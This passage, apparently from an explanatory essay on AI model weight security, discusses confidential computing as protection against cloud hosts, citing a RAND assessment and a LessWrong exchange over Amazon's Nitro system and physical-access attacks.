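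Confidential computing could also reduce the overlap between what a developer and its host must protect. It keeps data encrypted in memory and restricts access while a processor works on it, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step for protecting weights, though RAND considered it not ready for production use in mid-2024. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon's staff no means of reaching customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The host's building and staff belong on the developer's list until the developer can verify that the protection holds even against the host's own technicians, at which point they could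 move to a lower grade.
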